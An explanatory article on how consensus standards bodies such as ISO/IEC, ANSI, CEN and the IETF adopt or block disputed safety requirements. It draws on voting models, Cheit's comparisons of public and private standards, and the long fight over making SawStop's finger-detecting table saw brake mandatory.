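# Can voluntary consensus standards settle disputed safety requirements?

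## How consensus standards are made, and what a disputed requirement is

A technical standard sets out what a product, system or organisation must do to conform. Some standards make parts fit together. Others aim at safety, for example by setting the weight that a chair must hold. Volunteer committees run by organisations called standards bodies write many of them. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) work worldwide, and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are the three recognised European bodies. In the United States, many private developers, such as UL and ASTM International, write standards, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits developers that follow its procedures. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols of the internet, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes those of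 the web.

A consensus standard is a technical rule that a standards committee adopts under procedures requiring broad agreement and a response to objections, but not unanimity. Most clauses cause little dispute. A disputed requirement is a proposed safety, security or privacy rule that a substantial group of participants opposes because of cost, feasibility or principle. Committees have faced such disputes over power tools, railway software and encryption, and now face them over AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages.

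### One proposal from draft to publication

Suppose a country's standards body wants an international standard for portable electric heaters, with a clause that a heater must cut its own power when it tips over. ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in their Directives, a single rulebook for both organisations. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, gave 5 October 2026 as the date the rulebook would replace the older, partly separate rules.

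The proposer submits a justification, the name of a project leader and at least an outline of a draft. The committee then has twelve weeks to vote. Its members are either P-members, countries that have committed to take part in the work, or O-members, which observe. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of the P-members voting approve it and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, nominate experts. A no vote is not counted unless the country gives a reason.

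The experts write a working draft, and the committee secretariat circulates the next version to all members, who have at least eight weeks to comment. Manufacturers who think the tip-over switch is too expensive normally object at this stage, through their national delegations. The committee has to respond to every comment, and it circulates new drafts until the chair finds consensus or the committee gives up.

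ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also try to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. The committee's leadership decides whether objectors are an important part of the interests concerned. If they are, the leadership must try in good faith to satisfy them, but it need not succeed. Under the Directives, sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". Objectors who are overruled can appeal. A chair who is unsure whether there is consensus may rely on a two-thirds vote of the committee's participating members (P-members). A chair who fears that the dispute endangers the rest of the document can more easily soften or drop the clause.

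The next stage is the enquiry, in which all national bodies vote over twelve weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. A final six-week vote applies the same test, and no one may make technical changes to the text at this stage. The committee can skip this vote if the enquiry led to no technical changes. The comment and voting periods alone take 38 weeks at their default lengths.

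If the final vote fails, the committee can redraft the text, cancel the project or publish a Technical Specification, a lesser document that needs approval from only two-thirds of the P-members voting. The heater clause might survive in a Technical Specification. Its supporters might also take it to another body, a move known as venue shifting. If the committee never agrees, the fallback applies, which may be no rule, the old standard or a rule imposed by a regulator. Participants who like the fallback have little reason to compromise.

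### What it takes to approve a text, and to block one

A blocking minority is the smallest group whose opposition stops a standard, and its size varies from body to body. ANSI (2025) lets each accredited developer set its exact voting rule and offers one formula as an example; ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that the 2025 requirements still apply unchanged. CEN-CENELEC (2026) use weighted votes. The IETF does not vote, and *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014, RFC 7282) explains why.

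| Body | What approval takes | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| ANSI-accredited developers (example rule) | A majority of the committee votes, and at least two-thirds of those voting, leaving out abstentions, approve | Just over a third of those voting |
| ISO/IEC | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against | Just over a quarter of all votes, or just over a third of P-members' votes |
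| CEN | 55% of votes, from countries with 65% of the population of all those voting | Over 45% of votes, or countries with over 35% of that population |
| CENELEC | A simple majority, and 71% of weighted votes | Half the votes, or over 29% of weighted votes |
| IETF | The chair finds "rough consensus" | A sound technical objection that the group has not answered |

These rules give a minority more power than a two-thirds majority requirement alone would. If thirty P-members and nobody else vote on an ISO draft, eight votes against will defeat it, even if the other 22 members vote in favor.

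In the United States, the make-up of the committee matters as much as the threshold. ANSI's criteria usually allow no single interest category (producers, users and so on) more than a third of the seats on a committee that deals with safety. If a committee of thirty has ten manufacturers who all vote no, and the other twenty members vote yes, the standard passes with exactly two-thirds. If one of the twenty abstains, support falls to 19 out of 29 and the standard fails. So an industry that holds a third of the seats and votes together can still block a standard unless every other member votes for it. ANSI also requires the developer to answer each objector in writing and to report unresolved objections to the whole committee so that members can change their votes.

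CEN weights votes by population, so a few large countries can block a European standard. For ordinary work, a text that fails this count can still be approved in a second one restricted to "Blue-type" members, roughly the standards bodies of the EU and its closest partners. For work that the European Commission has requested, both counts always take place, and the Blue-type result decides if they disagree. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* attributes this arrangement to a 2022 change in EU law.

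These votes matter because members must normally adopt an approved European standard within six months and withdraw national standards that conflict with it. Members also accept a "standstill" from the day the project starts, so a country that wants a stricter heater standard cannot publish its own without permission while the European committee is still debating.

The IETF does not decide by vote, because it has no members and so no way to settle who could vote. Instead, a working group's chair looks for objections. Resnick advises chairs to ask who cannot live with a proposal, not who likes it. The group must address every technical objection but need not accommodate it. If an objection remains, but the chair judges that participants understood the problem, weighed it and had good reason to go ahead, the group has rough consensus and the work continues.

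Resnick gives two examples to show that consensus does not depend on headcount. In the first, a hundred people support a protocol, and a few warn that it will congest the network because it cannot slow down. Nobody answers the warning, so there is no consensus. In the second, a handful of experts choose a well-known algorithm, but one colleague prefers a more elegant one and recruits a hundred people to write in. The recruits have no reply when the chair asks about the risks of an untried design, and the chair may rule against all of them. Resnick also warns against horse-trading, in which two camps each drop their objections to the other's flawed proposal and both flaws end up in the standard.

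RFC 7282 explains principles and is not a binding procedure. The binding text, from 1998, states that 51% of a group is not rough consensus and that "99% is better than rough". The working group revising it found those figures confusing, according to meeting slides (IETF, 2025), and the proposed replacement, *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, Schinazi and Bradner, 2026), omits them. *Making Decisions in the IETF* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026) would go further and have the chair record each persistent objection as either upheld, which stops the proposal, or discounted, with reasons that anyone can appeal. Both 2026 texts are still drafts.

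### Who attends and who pays

Engineers, designers and supply-chain managers from industry do much of the drafting of standards, according to *You Can Help*, a public guide from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. Consumer advocates, injured people or their survivors, officials, test laboratories, academics, doctors and lawyers also take part. Most American standards developers charge membership fees but often waive them for consumers who ask.

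The fee for taking part in standards work is usually a smaller cost than travel and experts' time. ISO/IEC include both of these in the cost of a standard, and in practice an expert's employer tends to pay for them. A manufacturer with a product line at stake can keep an engineer on a committee for years, but few consumer groups can do the same.

Standards bodies deal with this imbalance in different ways. ANSI's rules generally put consultants in the interest category of whoever sponsors them, but a developer need not test for dominance by one interest unless somebody complains in writing. In CEN and CENELEC, only national bodies vote. European consumer groups and small-business associations can send a non-voting observer, whose sustained opposition the chair should record. Anyone can join an IETF mailing list, and participants speak as individuals, though they may work for companies in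 the industry. Two of the three editors of the draft procedures work for Akamai and Google.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

No one has to follow a voluntary standard just because a committee published it. Most of its force comes from outside the committee, most directly from law. When a regulator cites a standard in a regulation, a technique called incorporation by reference, compliance becomes a legal duty.

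American policy favours the use of voluntary consensus standards. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the President, issued Circular A-119 in 1982, according to CPSC. In the current text, a 2016 revision later reposted online (OMB 2020), OMB directs agencies to use these standards in place of "government-unique standards", except where that would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical". Congress had written the same preference into the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995. OMB's stated aims are largely economic. It wants to save the government the cost of writing its own standards, make purchases and compliance cheaper, and draw on private expertise. Agencies keep some freedom and may, for instance, stay with an old edition of a standard if a new one raises compliance costs by more than its benefits justify.

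The preference is stronger for consumer products. Since 1981 the law has required CPSC to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing a mandatory rule if the standard would adequately reduce the risk and substantial compliance is likely. Manufacturers thus have good reason to write a standard just strict enough to avoid a mandatory rule, and less reason to go beyond it.

Under EU law, legislators set essential requirements for a type of product, and European standards bodies write the detail. A product that follows a harmonised standard (one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal) is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Under the regulation that governs this system (European Union, 2012), essential requirements should be precise enough that standards bodies will not misread them.

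Buyers, insurers and courts also push companies to follow standards. Circular A-119 covers federal purchasing as well as regulation, and a supplier who ignores a standard named in a contract loses the sale. Fire insurers can make cover conditional on sprinklers or alarms meeting a named standard, and UL began in the 1890s as a laboratory that insurers financed. In American negligence cases, following an industry standard is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios, although most of the trade did the same.

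### Performance and process requirements

A performance requirement states a testable result. CPSC gives the example of an office chair that must hold a stated weight, though the maker can choose the materials and design. A process requirement states steps a firm must take or documents it must produce, without fixing the result. ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, contains many process requirements. For example, a firm must define, apply and document a method for assessing its security risks. Two firms can both satisfy that clause while one tolerates ten times as much risk as the other.

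A process requirement is sometimes the best option because nobody has a test for the result. It is also a convenient way out of a dispute. Manufacturers who would oppose a tip-over test through every ballot might accept a duty to assess and document the tip-over hazard. The committee could then report that it had dealt with the hazard, even if the heaters on sale stayed the same.

### Two suspicions

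Critics of consensus standards tend to suspect either that the result is a lowest common denominator, no stricter than the least willing participants will accept, or that committees write down incumbent practice, meaning what the leading firms already do. People often confuse these two suspicions, but they concern different parties.

The two criticisms of standards committees can predict different rules for how quickly a heater must shut off after it falls over. Suppose the most reluctant manufacturer will accept a limit of thirty seconds, the market leaders already sell heaters that shut off within five, and fire officials want one second. If the committee adopts whatever its least willing member will accept, the limit will be thirty seconds. If it adopts the leading firms' existing practice, the limit will be five, which costs those firms nothing and forces the others to redesign. The five-second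 rule might prevent many fires and also benefit the leaders commercially. Only a one-second rule would contradict both predictions. The two criticisms predict the same rule when the leading firms are also the most reluctant, as can happen when an outsider owns the safer technology.

None of the bodies above gives a single reluctant firm a veto, which rules out the crudest form of the first suspicion. The suspicion remains open for groups large enough to block, or large enough that a chair would rather placate them. Formal voting models and the political scientist Ross Cheit's comparison of public and private standards bear on how often that happens. The IETF's guidance gives some support to the second suspicion. In both of Resnick's examples where a group properly overrides the dissenter, it chooses familiar technology over a more elegant new design because untested designs carry risk. Nottingham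 and Resnick would also let chairs weigh whether implementers are interested in a proposal.

If a committee adopted a requirement over the sustained opposition of a substantial group, and the requirement made the opponents change their products, that would be evidence against the claim that consensus standards settle on the lowest common denominator. If no leading firm met a requirement when the committee adopted it, or if the requirement banned something the leaders were then doing, that would be evidence against the claim that standards codify incumbent practice. One such case shows that a claim doesn't always hold, but it may still usually hold.

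Some apparent counterexamples are weak evidence. If a regulator had already threatened to impose the strict rule, the committee's vote is better evidence of the threat's effect than of what consensus can achieve. A strict clause with broad exemptions may not bind anyone who objected to it. The record is also skewed, because requirements that supporters never proposed, knowing they would lose, leave no minutes or ballots.

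## What voting models and comparisons of public and private standards predict

A standards committee that needs a large majority can adopt a rule that its most reluctant members dislike. How strict that rule can be depends mostly on what applies if the committee adopts nothing.

### A committee of ten

Suppose ten people are deciding how strict a safety rule should be on a scale from 1 to 10, and each prefers a different level. Each person compares a proposal with the fallback, which is the level that applies if the proposal fails, and votes for whichever is closer to their preferred level. A proposal needs eight votes to pass.

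If the fallback is an old standard at level 2, the members at 1 and 2 will vote against anything stricter, so a stricter proposal needs everyone else's vote. The member at 3 is the hardest of the others to win over, and will accept a stricter rule only if it is closer to 3 than the fallback is, which means below 4. A proposal at 4 or above has at most seven sure votes. The committee can therefore tighten the rule only to just under 4, although its members' average preference is 5.5.

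In a committee of ten members who each prefer a different strictness level from 1 to 10, a new standard might need eight votes. If the old standard is at 5, five members want a stricter rule and four want a laxer one. Neither side has eight votes, so the rule stays at 5. The committee also can't agree on a change if a regulator will impose level 8 unless it adopts something else. Seven members want a laxer rule, which is one vote short, because the member at 8 is content and the members at 9 and 10 want a stricter one. In this committee, no proposal can replace a fallback from 3 to 8.

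The fallback, meaning the level that applies if the committee can't agree, matters more than the average opinion. Suppose an accident persuades all seven members at levels 4 to 10 to want level 10. The average preference rises from 5.5 to 7.6, but with an old standard at 2 the committee still can't reach 4, because it needs the member at 3. If the original committee had no old standard, the fallback would be level 0. The member at 3 would then accept anything under 6, because it would be closer to 3 than 0 is. A weak old standard can therefore limit a committee more than having no standard would.

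A regulator's threat can change what a committee will accept even if the members doubt that the regulator will act. Suppose the old standard is at 2 again, and everyone sees an even chance that the regulator will impose level 8 if the committee does nothing. For the member at 3, doing nothing now means ending up one step away or five steps away, an average of three. That member will accept anything under 6, and so will the seven members who want stricter rules. The threat raises the limit from 4 to 6 before the regulator has written a rule.

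In real committees, members also trade votes and add exemptions, and whoever drafts the proposal can propose a requirement well below the limit. But the example shows that when nobody has a veto, the member whose vote completes the majority, here the third most reluctant, sets the limit.

### Consensus as a waiting contest

Many committees would rather talk until opposition fades than count votes. The economics paper *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe 2009, published in a journal in 2012) models this as a war of attrition. Two firms each sponsor a proposal, and the committee can adopt only one. The firms can't compromise or pay each other, and each knows the quality of its own proposal but not the other's. The contest ends when one firm gives in.

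Both firms gain from having a standard, but the winner gains more. Farrell and Simcoe measure this "vested interest" as *v*, the winner's extra share divided by the loser's share, so *v* is 1 if winning is worth twice as much as losing. A firm with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer, and the firm with the worse proposal concedes first. The better proposal therefore wins, but only after a delay.

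If the quality *q* of each proposal is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their formula for how long a firm will hold out becomes:

$$t(q) = -\frac{v}{r}\ln(1-q^2)$$

Here *r* is the rate at which firms discount the future. If *r* is 10% a year and *v* is 1, a firm with a middling proposal (*q* = 0.5) gives up after about 2.9 years, and a firm with a good one (*q* = 0.8) after about ten. If winning is worth only 20% more than losing, those waits fall to seven months and two years. The worst case is a contest between two good proposals, where the industry waits years for a standard only slightly better than the alternative.

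Farrell and Simcoe propose letting a neutral party end the contest, even one that can't judge the proposals and has to pick at random. This could be a government agency with a deadline, a neutral bloc of committee members or a very large customer. Letting the firms argue for a while and then choosing at random can be better than choosing at random immediately or letting them argue endlessly. Standards bodies can also reduce the firms' vested interests, for example with rules on how the winner must license its patents.

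The contest favors patient firms, and firms can be patient for reasons other than having a good proposal. Farrell and Simcoe note that small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard, so large firms may be able to outwait them. This is one way incumbent practice could become the standard without being the better option.

The model assumes that both firms would rather have either proposal than no standard, which is reasonable for plugs or file formats. The reviewer of *Engineering Rules*, a history of standardisation, similarly argues on the law blog Notice & Comment that when the question is whether parts fit together, almost everyone cares more about having one rule than about which rule it is. The reviewer doubts that standards bodies do as well on safety, where one side's gain is more often the other's loss.

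A manufacturer who opposes a tip-over switch for heaters may prefer no rule to any rule. That manufacturer loses nothing by waiting, because it can keep selling heaters without the switch while discussion continues, so the side that wanted the rule may give up first. If a stricter regulation were set to take effect after a deadline, the manufacturer would again lose by waiting.

### How much delay commercial interests cause

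*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, published in a journal in 2012) measures delay at the IETF, which publishes its drafts and mailing lists. It covers drafts that working groups received between 1993 and 2003. Over that period the internet changed from an academic network into a commercial one, and the private sector's share of IETF participants grew from about half in 1993 to over 80% by 2001.

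Delay caused by commercial conflict is hard to separate from ordinary slowness, so Simcoe compares IETF standards with documents that the IETF publishes but does not endorse as standards. Both go through the same publication process, often in the same working groups, but firms have much less reason to fight over the unendorsed documents. Standards took an average of 774 days from first submission to final revision, compared with 595 for unendorsed documents.

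Some of that gap could arise because standards are harder to write. Simcoe therefore tested whether the gap was wider in working groups with more commercial participants, measured by the share of email domains on each group's list that belonged to .com or .net organisations. Each extra percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Private-sector participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies about eight more months for a typical standard. The effect was larger for standards close to the applications people use, where the technology was changing faster. Proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer than others. Simcoe suggests these authors may have been less able or less willing to make concessions.

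This is good evidence that commercial stakes slow down a consensus process. It is weaker evidence about safety rules, because the study measured how long standards took, not how strict they were, and most of the standards were about making systems work together. An email domain is also a rough measure of commercial interest. Some delay is useful, since a technology may improve while people argue about it.

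### Four pairs of public and private standards

Cheit (1990), in *Setting Safety Standards*, examined whether private standards are laxer than public ones. Cheit looked for hazards on which a private body and a federal agency had each written a standard, found few, and chose grain elevators, woodstoves, aircraft fire safety and gas space heaters. Cheit conducted 72 interviews, read committee documents and observed a committee at work. The choice of cases favoured the private side, because Cheit wanted to see how well private standard setting could do and so picked organisations with good reputations and left out trade associations.

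The grain elevator case fits the conventional view that private standards are lax. A small grain dust explosion throws settled dust into the air, where it fuels a much bigger one. Between 1976 and 1987, explosions in American grain facilities killed 146 people. Research sponsored by the industry found that a layer of dust a hundredth of an inch thick could spread an explosion. Yet the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a large membership body that writes fire codes, required only that "dust shall be removed concurrently with operations". Committee members laughed when asked what this meant. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, later required operators to act once dust in the most dangerous areas was an eighth of an inch deep.

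The committee set no precise limit, although Continental Grain, whose representative chaired the committee, and the insurer Factory Mutual both used an eighth of an inch in their internal rules. The committee therefore required less than a leading firm already required of itself, which fits the lowest common denominator better than incumbent practice. Cheit found that fear of lawsuits was a large part of the reason. Two explosions in 1977 had led to settlements of about $25 million each, and a precise limit would have helped future plaintiffs. In 1985 the committee extended some requirements to existing elevators, but its chairman said it meant to leave out anything that needed "even a dime of investment".

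The committee did become stricter when the fallback changed. In 1980, as OSHA began to consider a rule, it moved several requirements from an advisory appendix into the main text, including devices that stop a conveyor when its belt slows down. Some members privately told Cheit that they had hoped to forestall an OSHA rule. Even then, the new requirements covered only new elevators. OSHA issued its rule on the last day of 1987, ten years after the explosions that prompted it, and a federal appeals court sent the dust limit back for the agency to reconsider the limit's cost.

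In the aircraft case, the private standard was the stricter one. NFPA's 1984 standard for hand-held fire extinguishers required more than twice as many as its old version, banned carbon dioxide extinguishers and required one within thirty feet of every passenger. The Federal Aviation Administration's 1985 rule required fewer extinguishers and still allowed carbon dioxide. NFPA's committee had approved its changes a month before the fire on an Air Canada flight that pushed the agency to act, so the threat of regulation after that fire can't explain the strictness. Cheit attributes it to the fire safety engineers on the committee, who tended to favour more protection without weighing its cost.

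This is weaker evidence against the lowest-common-denominator prediction than it looks. Cheit found no sign that airlines or aircraft makers used the NFPA standard, so it may have cost its potential opponents nothing. Boeing had also been fitting halon extinguishers, the newer type, on all its new aircraft since 1979. The committee asked less of the airlines where they faced a recurring cost. It covered practice on live fires only in an appendix. It also allowed flexible hoses but did not require them, although an airline's tests suggested that hoses could make an extinguisher almost ten times more effective.

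UL's woodstove standard included demanding fire tests, one of which imitates burning a Christmas tree in the stove. UL had been certifying stoves for more than 25 years before it published the standard in 1979, so the standard was not a reaction to CPSC. But it left out creosote, a tar that builds up in chimneys and accounted for about 60% of woodstove fires. Several reviewers objected, and UL told them that research might make a test possible later. Promises like this won over every reviewer who had voted no except an association of building officials, which had objected on other grounds. UL asked for six more months to persuade the association, and the standard then went to ANSI with no unresolved objections. An independent laboratory was already running creosote tests, and a UL engineer told Cheit that UL would add one if the industry asked for it and paid. CPSC did no better, since its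 rule covered only labels.

For gas space heaters, Cheit compared CPSC's mandatory standard with one from a committee supervised by the American Gas Association's laboratories. Across all four pairs, Cheit concluded that public standards were generally stricter, and more often too strict, but that private standards were sometimes surprisingly strict. Private committees were strictest on equipment, where engineers were comfortable, and weakest on cleaning, training and other matters they saw as management's responsibility. Agencies were more willing to set early deadlines and require unproven technology. Private bodies started earlier and kept revising their standards, while agencies tended to write one rule after a disaster and not revise it.

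If this pattern holds, a consensus committee is more likely to adopt a strict rule about a familiar device than one that governs a firm's operations or depends on a new invention. Four American cases from the 1980s can't establish that, but researchers could test the prediction on other cases.

### The harsher verdict of 1970

Twenty years earlier, the federal National Commission on Product Safety had come to a much more negative conclusion. It held 22 days of hearings between 1968 and 1970, according to *Governing Safety*, a history of those hearings. UL, several trade associations and ANSI's predecessor argued there that industry could regulate itself. The commission disagreed, and its report helped lead to the law that created CPSC in 1972.

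The commission's chairman, Arnold Elkind, told senators in the hearing published as the Senate Committee on Commerce's *National Commission on Product Safety* (1970) that household products were associated with 20 million injuries and 30,000 deaths a year. He blamed consensus because it "permits the least responsible members of an industry to retard progress". Consumer representatives on committees were often token members, without enough votes to defeat a standard. One of his examples was the glass in sliding doors, which injured about 150,000 people a year, even though safety glass that would have prevented most of the injuries already existed.

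The commission was looking for dangerous products, so it found standards that had failed or were missing, while Cheit studied well-regarded organisations. Neither sample was representative, so we can't tell from either how often private standards are too weak.

They also differ on the cause. If the problem is the least responsible manufacturers, a committee could fix it by making them easier to outvote. But outvoting them would not have gotten UL a creosote test, which nobody would pay for, or removed the grain companies' fear of lawsuits. Cheit suggested changes outside the committees, such as reforming product liability law and teaching engineers differently.

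### Hardly anyone measures whether standards reduce harm

Strict standards are not necessarily effective. Elkind's totals included injuries that no standard could have prevented, and did not show how many injuries a better standard would have prevented. Cheit wanted to know whether certified woodstoves caused fewer fires than uncertified ones, but none of the fire databases recorded which stoves were certified.

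Standards bodies have only recently tried to work out a general method for measuring a standard's impact. *Principles for Measuring the Impact of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (ANSI and UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) distinguishes between a standard's effectiveness, which is its ability to reduce harm, and conformance, which is how many products meet it and how closely. Both affect how many injuries a standard prevents. If injuries are spread evenly across products, a strict rule that would prevent 80% of them, but that only one product in ten follows, prevents about 8%. A milder rule that would prevent 20%, and that nine products in ten follow, prevents 18%. NFPA's extinguisher standard may have been a strict rule that few followed.

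UL Standards & Engagement, the UL organisation that writes standards, tried the idea on its garage door standard, which is meant to stop automatic doors from trapping people. The injury data were incomplete, because the main national survey covers hospital emergency departments and misses people who went to a family doctor or an urgent care clinic. Researchers also need to know how many injuries there were before the standard and what else changed in the meantime. The two organisations have an interest in the answer, because they hope that evidence of impact will attract volunteers to their committees. In most disputes, then, researchers can tell how strict a rule was on paper and whether it changed products, but it is much harder to tell how many people it protected.

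### Five features to check in each case

Five features of a dispute help to predict how strict the resulting standard will be.

Without a test, the committee is likely to settle for a process requirement. But a lack of scientific certainty is often an excuse. The same NFPA committee that said it could not put a scientific number on dust required operators to clean grain dryers every 168 hours, because a week has 168 hours. UL's engineers chose the impact test for glass stove doors because it "seemed about right". The absence of a test therefore raises the questions of whether anyone tried to make one and who would have had to pay.

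The outcome also depends on who bears the cost and whether they can block the requirement. Large grain terminals already met most of OSHA's proposed requirements apart from the dust limit, while no more than 15% of small country elevators did. Leading firms have less reason to block a rule like that than one that makes them redesign their own products.

The fallback has to be the one members expected when they decided, including any regulation they thought was coming. Lawsuits are part of it too. Fear of them made the grain standard vaguer, but a manufacturer might also support a strict standard to reduce accidents and insurance costs.

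Losers may be able to take their proposal to another body. In a theory by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, a technology's sponsor picks the body friendliest to its interests among those whose approval will still convince users. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested this on the rules of real standards bodies. They found that one expected link, between the concessions a body demands and how friendly it is to users, was weaker where there were few bodies to choose from. Large firms have many to choose from. Farrell and Simcoe report that Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems each belonged to more than 150 standards bodies in 2003. Opponents can also weaken a standard by refusing to take part, without replacing it. The largest grain trade association refused to join NFPA's committees on grain dust or to call the result a national consensus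 standard, and committee members worried that organised opposition could make the whole effort fail.

Outcomes may also depend on who attends and whether they have the votes to change anything. Farrell and Simcoe cite an estimate that participating costs a medium or large company $50,000 a year per standards body. Insurers and engineers sometimes pushed the committees Cheit studied towards stricter rules, so a committee without consumers is not always lax. But OSHA had no seat on the grain dust committee when Cheit studied it. The committee's labour representative wanted it to address workers' health and safety, and got only an appendix that was not part of the requirements.

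## Table saws: the finger-detecting brake

A table saw has a motor-driven circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. In 2015, American emergency departments treated about 30,800 injuries from contact with the blade, including about 4,700 amputations. A brake that senses skin can turn most such injuries into small cuts. For more than twenty years, its supporters tried and failed to make it compulsory through UL's standards panel and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The lack of a test is one of the five features that help predict how strict a standard will be, but it cannot explain this failure because UL had a test.

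### How the brake works

Stephen Gass, a patent attorney, invented the brake, and SawStop began selling saws with it in 2004. The saw puts a small electrical signal on its blade. The human body conducts electricity, so a touch changes the signal. When the change passes a set limit, a circuit releases a spring that drives an aluminium block into the teeth. The block stops the blade, the blade's momentum carries it below the table, and the motor shuts off. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2017) gives the usual reaction time as under five milliseconds. The user must then replace the brake cartridge and often the blade.

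If a finger moves at one metre per second, a saw has about 3.5 milliseconds to get the blade out of the way before the cut exceeds 3.5 mm. CPSC engineers pushed a conductive rubber probe into running saws at that speed and measured cuts of 1.5 to 2.8 mm on a SawStop saw and 1.8 to 2.5 mm on a rival model Bosch released in 2016. Bosch's saw detects the finger the same way SawStop's does, but it fires a piston, much as a car fires an airbag, to push the blade under the table.

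Aluminium and very wet wood also conduct electricity and would set off either system, so users have to switch the detection off for those cuts. It comes back on after the saw stops.

### From the petition to the ballots

UL's panel for electric tools first met in February 2003. According to CPSC's *Table Saws* (2008), the panel received a proposal at that meeting that every table saw should detect contact with a person and react to limit the injury. Nobody was yet selling such a saw. In April, Gass and others from SawStop petitioned CPSC to make this feature a legal requirement.

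The panel did accept a simpler device. In January 2005 it added a requirement for a riving knife, a curved plate behind the blade that stops the cut board from pinching the blade and flying back at the user. European saws already had riving knives. Meanwhile, CPSC waited to see what the panel would do. In July 2006 Commissioner Nancy Nord voted to defer the petition, saying it was premature to start a formal rulemaking before the results of the industry's own efforts were clearer (Nord 2006, *Statement of the Honorable Nancy A. Nord*).

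The 2007 edition of UL 987, the standard that then covered table saws, went further and required a modular guard from January 2010. On older saws the blade guard, the plate behind the blade and the anti-kickback teeth formed a single unit, so a user who removed the plate to cut a groove lost all three. A user can take the modular guard off and leave the riving knife in place. Manufacturers introduced the design in 2007 and it was widely available by 2008, so the panel came close to codifying what established manufacturers were already doing.

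CPSC opened a rulemaking on blade injuries in October 2011, and UL began work on a test for the brake. The test had to specify a hand speed and a maximum depth of cut. Caroleene Paul, a CPSC engineer, recorded the dispute over hand speed in her log, *Underwriters Laboratories (UL) Table Saw Working Group Meeting* (Paul, 2011). The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade association, had told CPSC that a hand could move at 5 metres per second when the wood kicks back and at 1.5 when the user slips. UL's engineers had more than 1,100 reports from SawStop customers whose brakes had fired, which suggested a speed of about 0.8 metres per second. The institute rejected SawStop's data as unrepresentative. Depth of cut increases linearly with hand speed, so a test at 5 metres per second would have been far harder to pass.

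UL set the limit on cut depth at 4 mm below the surface of the skin, which its researchers considered the dividing line between a simple cut and one that needs more serious treatment. Under a 2014 draft, saws would be tested at three hand speeds, and CPSC (2014) wrote to UL to support it. In 2015, UL asked its panel to vote on the requirement, with a limit of 4 mm at one metre per second. It tried again in 2016 with UL 62841-3-1, the standard that was to replace the table saw part of UL 987. CPSC staff backed both proposals. In a letter to UL, Paul (2016) also supported giving makers of small bench saws extra time to comply.

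Both ballots failed. The National Consumers League (2016), a consumer group that campaigned for the brake, reported that the panel's 21 voting members rejected the first version 14 to 7. By its count, 15 of the 21 were current or former industry employees or trade association staff, and of those only SawStop voted yes. The other six yes votes came from three consumer members, UL's representative and two others. The League said the same bloc defeated the second version.

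The League blamed the make-up of the panel, and the vote supports that explanation. If industry had held seven of the 21 seats, including SawStop's, and only the other six industry members had voted no, the proposal would have passed by 15 to 6. The Power Tool Institute says the panel works under ANSI's rules on balance. The League's count includes former employees, whom UL may have classed differently, but a panel on which 14 members vote with the main manufacturers will not adopt a rule those manufacturers oppose.

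In August 2016 UL published UL 62841-3-1 without requiring the brake. It follows a 2014 IEC standard, whose drafters had also considered requiring the technology and decided against it. The League pointed out that Power Tool Institute staff managed the American committee for that standard, so going to a different standards body would not have helped SawStop much. In July 2017 UL published its test as a Recommended Practice, which describes how laboratories should measure the cut but requires nothing of saw makers.

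CPSC's open rulemaking gave manufacturers little reason to drop their opposition to UL's proposal. The rule CPSC was considering would also have required something like the brake, but the government might not have imposed it for years, if ever. A manufacturer that voted for UL's proposal would have accepted the cost immediately.

### The manufacturers' case

The manufacturers' strongest objection concerned patents. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* counts about 75 active American patents on the technology. It says that SawStop once asked for a royalty of 8% of the retail price of every saw with the brake, and later turned down offers to license the technology. UL, ANSI and IEC all expect owners of patents essential to a standard to license them on fair terms. According to the institute, UL asked SawStop in 2014 which of its patents the proposed requirement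 would involve, and SawStop replied only that it reserved all its rights. Any panel, whatever its membership, would then have had reason to hesitate.

Bosch's experience justified the fear. SawStop filed a complaint with the US International Trade Commission in July 2015. In January 2017 the commission found that Bosch's saw infringed two SawStop patents and barred Bosch from importing it. Bosch's saw had passed CPSC's cutting test, so even a rule that named no technology could have left one supplier in control of the only practical way to comply. CPSC replied that a rule would encourage new designs, and cited a system from the Austrian firm Felder that senses a hand before it touches the blade. Felder offered that system only as an option on its most expensive saw, and the institute reports that SawStop sued Felder over patents in May 2024.

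Price mattered most for bench saws, the small portable type that makes up about 79% of sales. The cheapest cost about $140, while SawStop's cheapest saw cost $900. CPSC itself expected the price of the cheapest bench saws to more than double, to $400 or more. Each time SawStop's brake fires, the owner also has to replace the cartridge and blade, which the institute says costs $155 to $210 in total. Damp wood can set the brake off by mistake. The institute argues that some buyers would switch to handheld circular saws, which are more dangerous for the same cuts. It also argues that owners of SawStop saws touch the blade nearly five times as often as other users because they feel safe. That comparison is weak because SawStop can count every activation, while most owners of other saws never report an injury.

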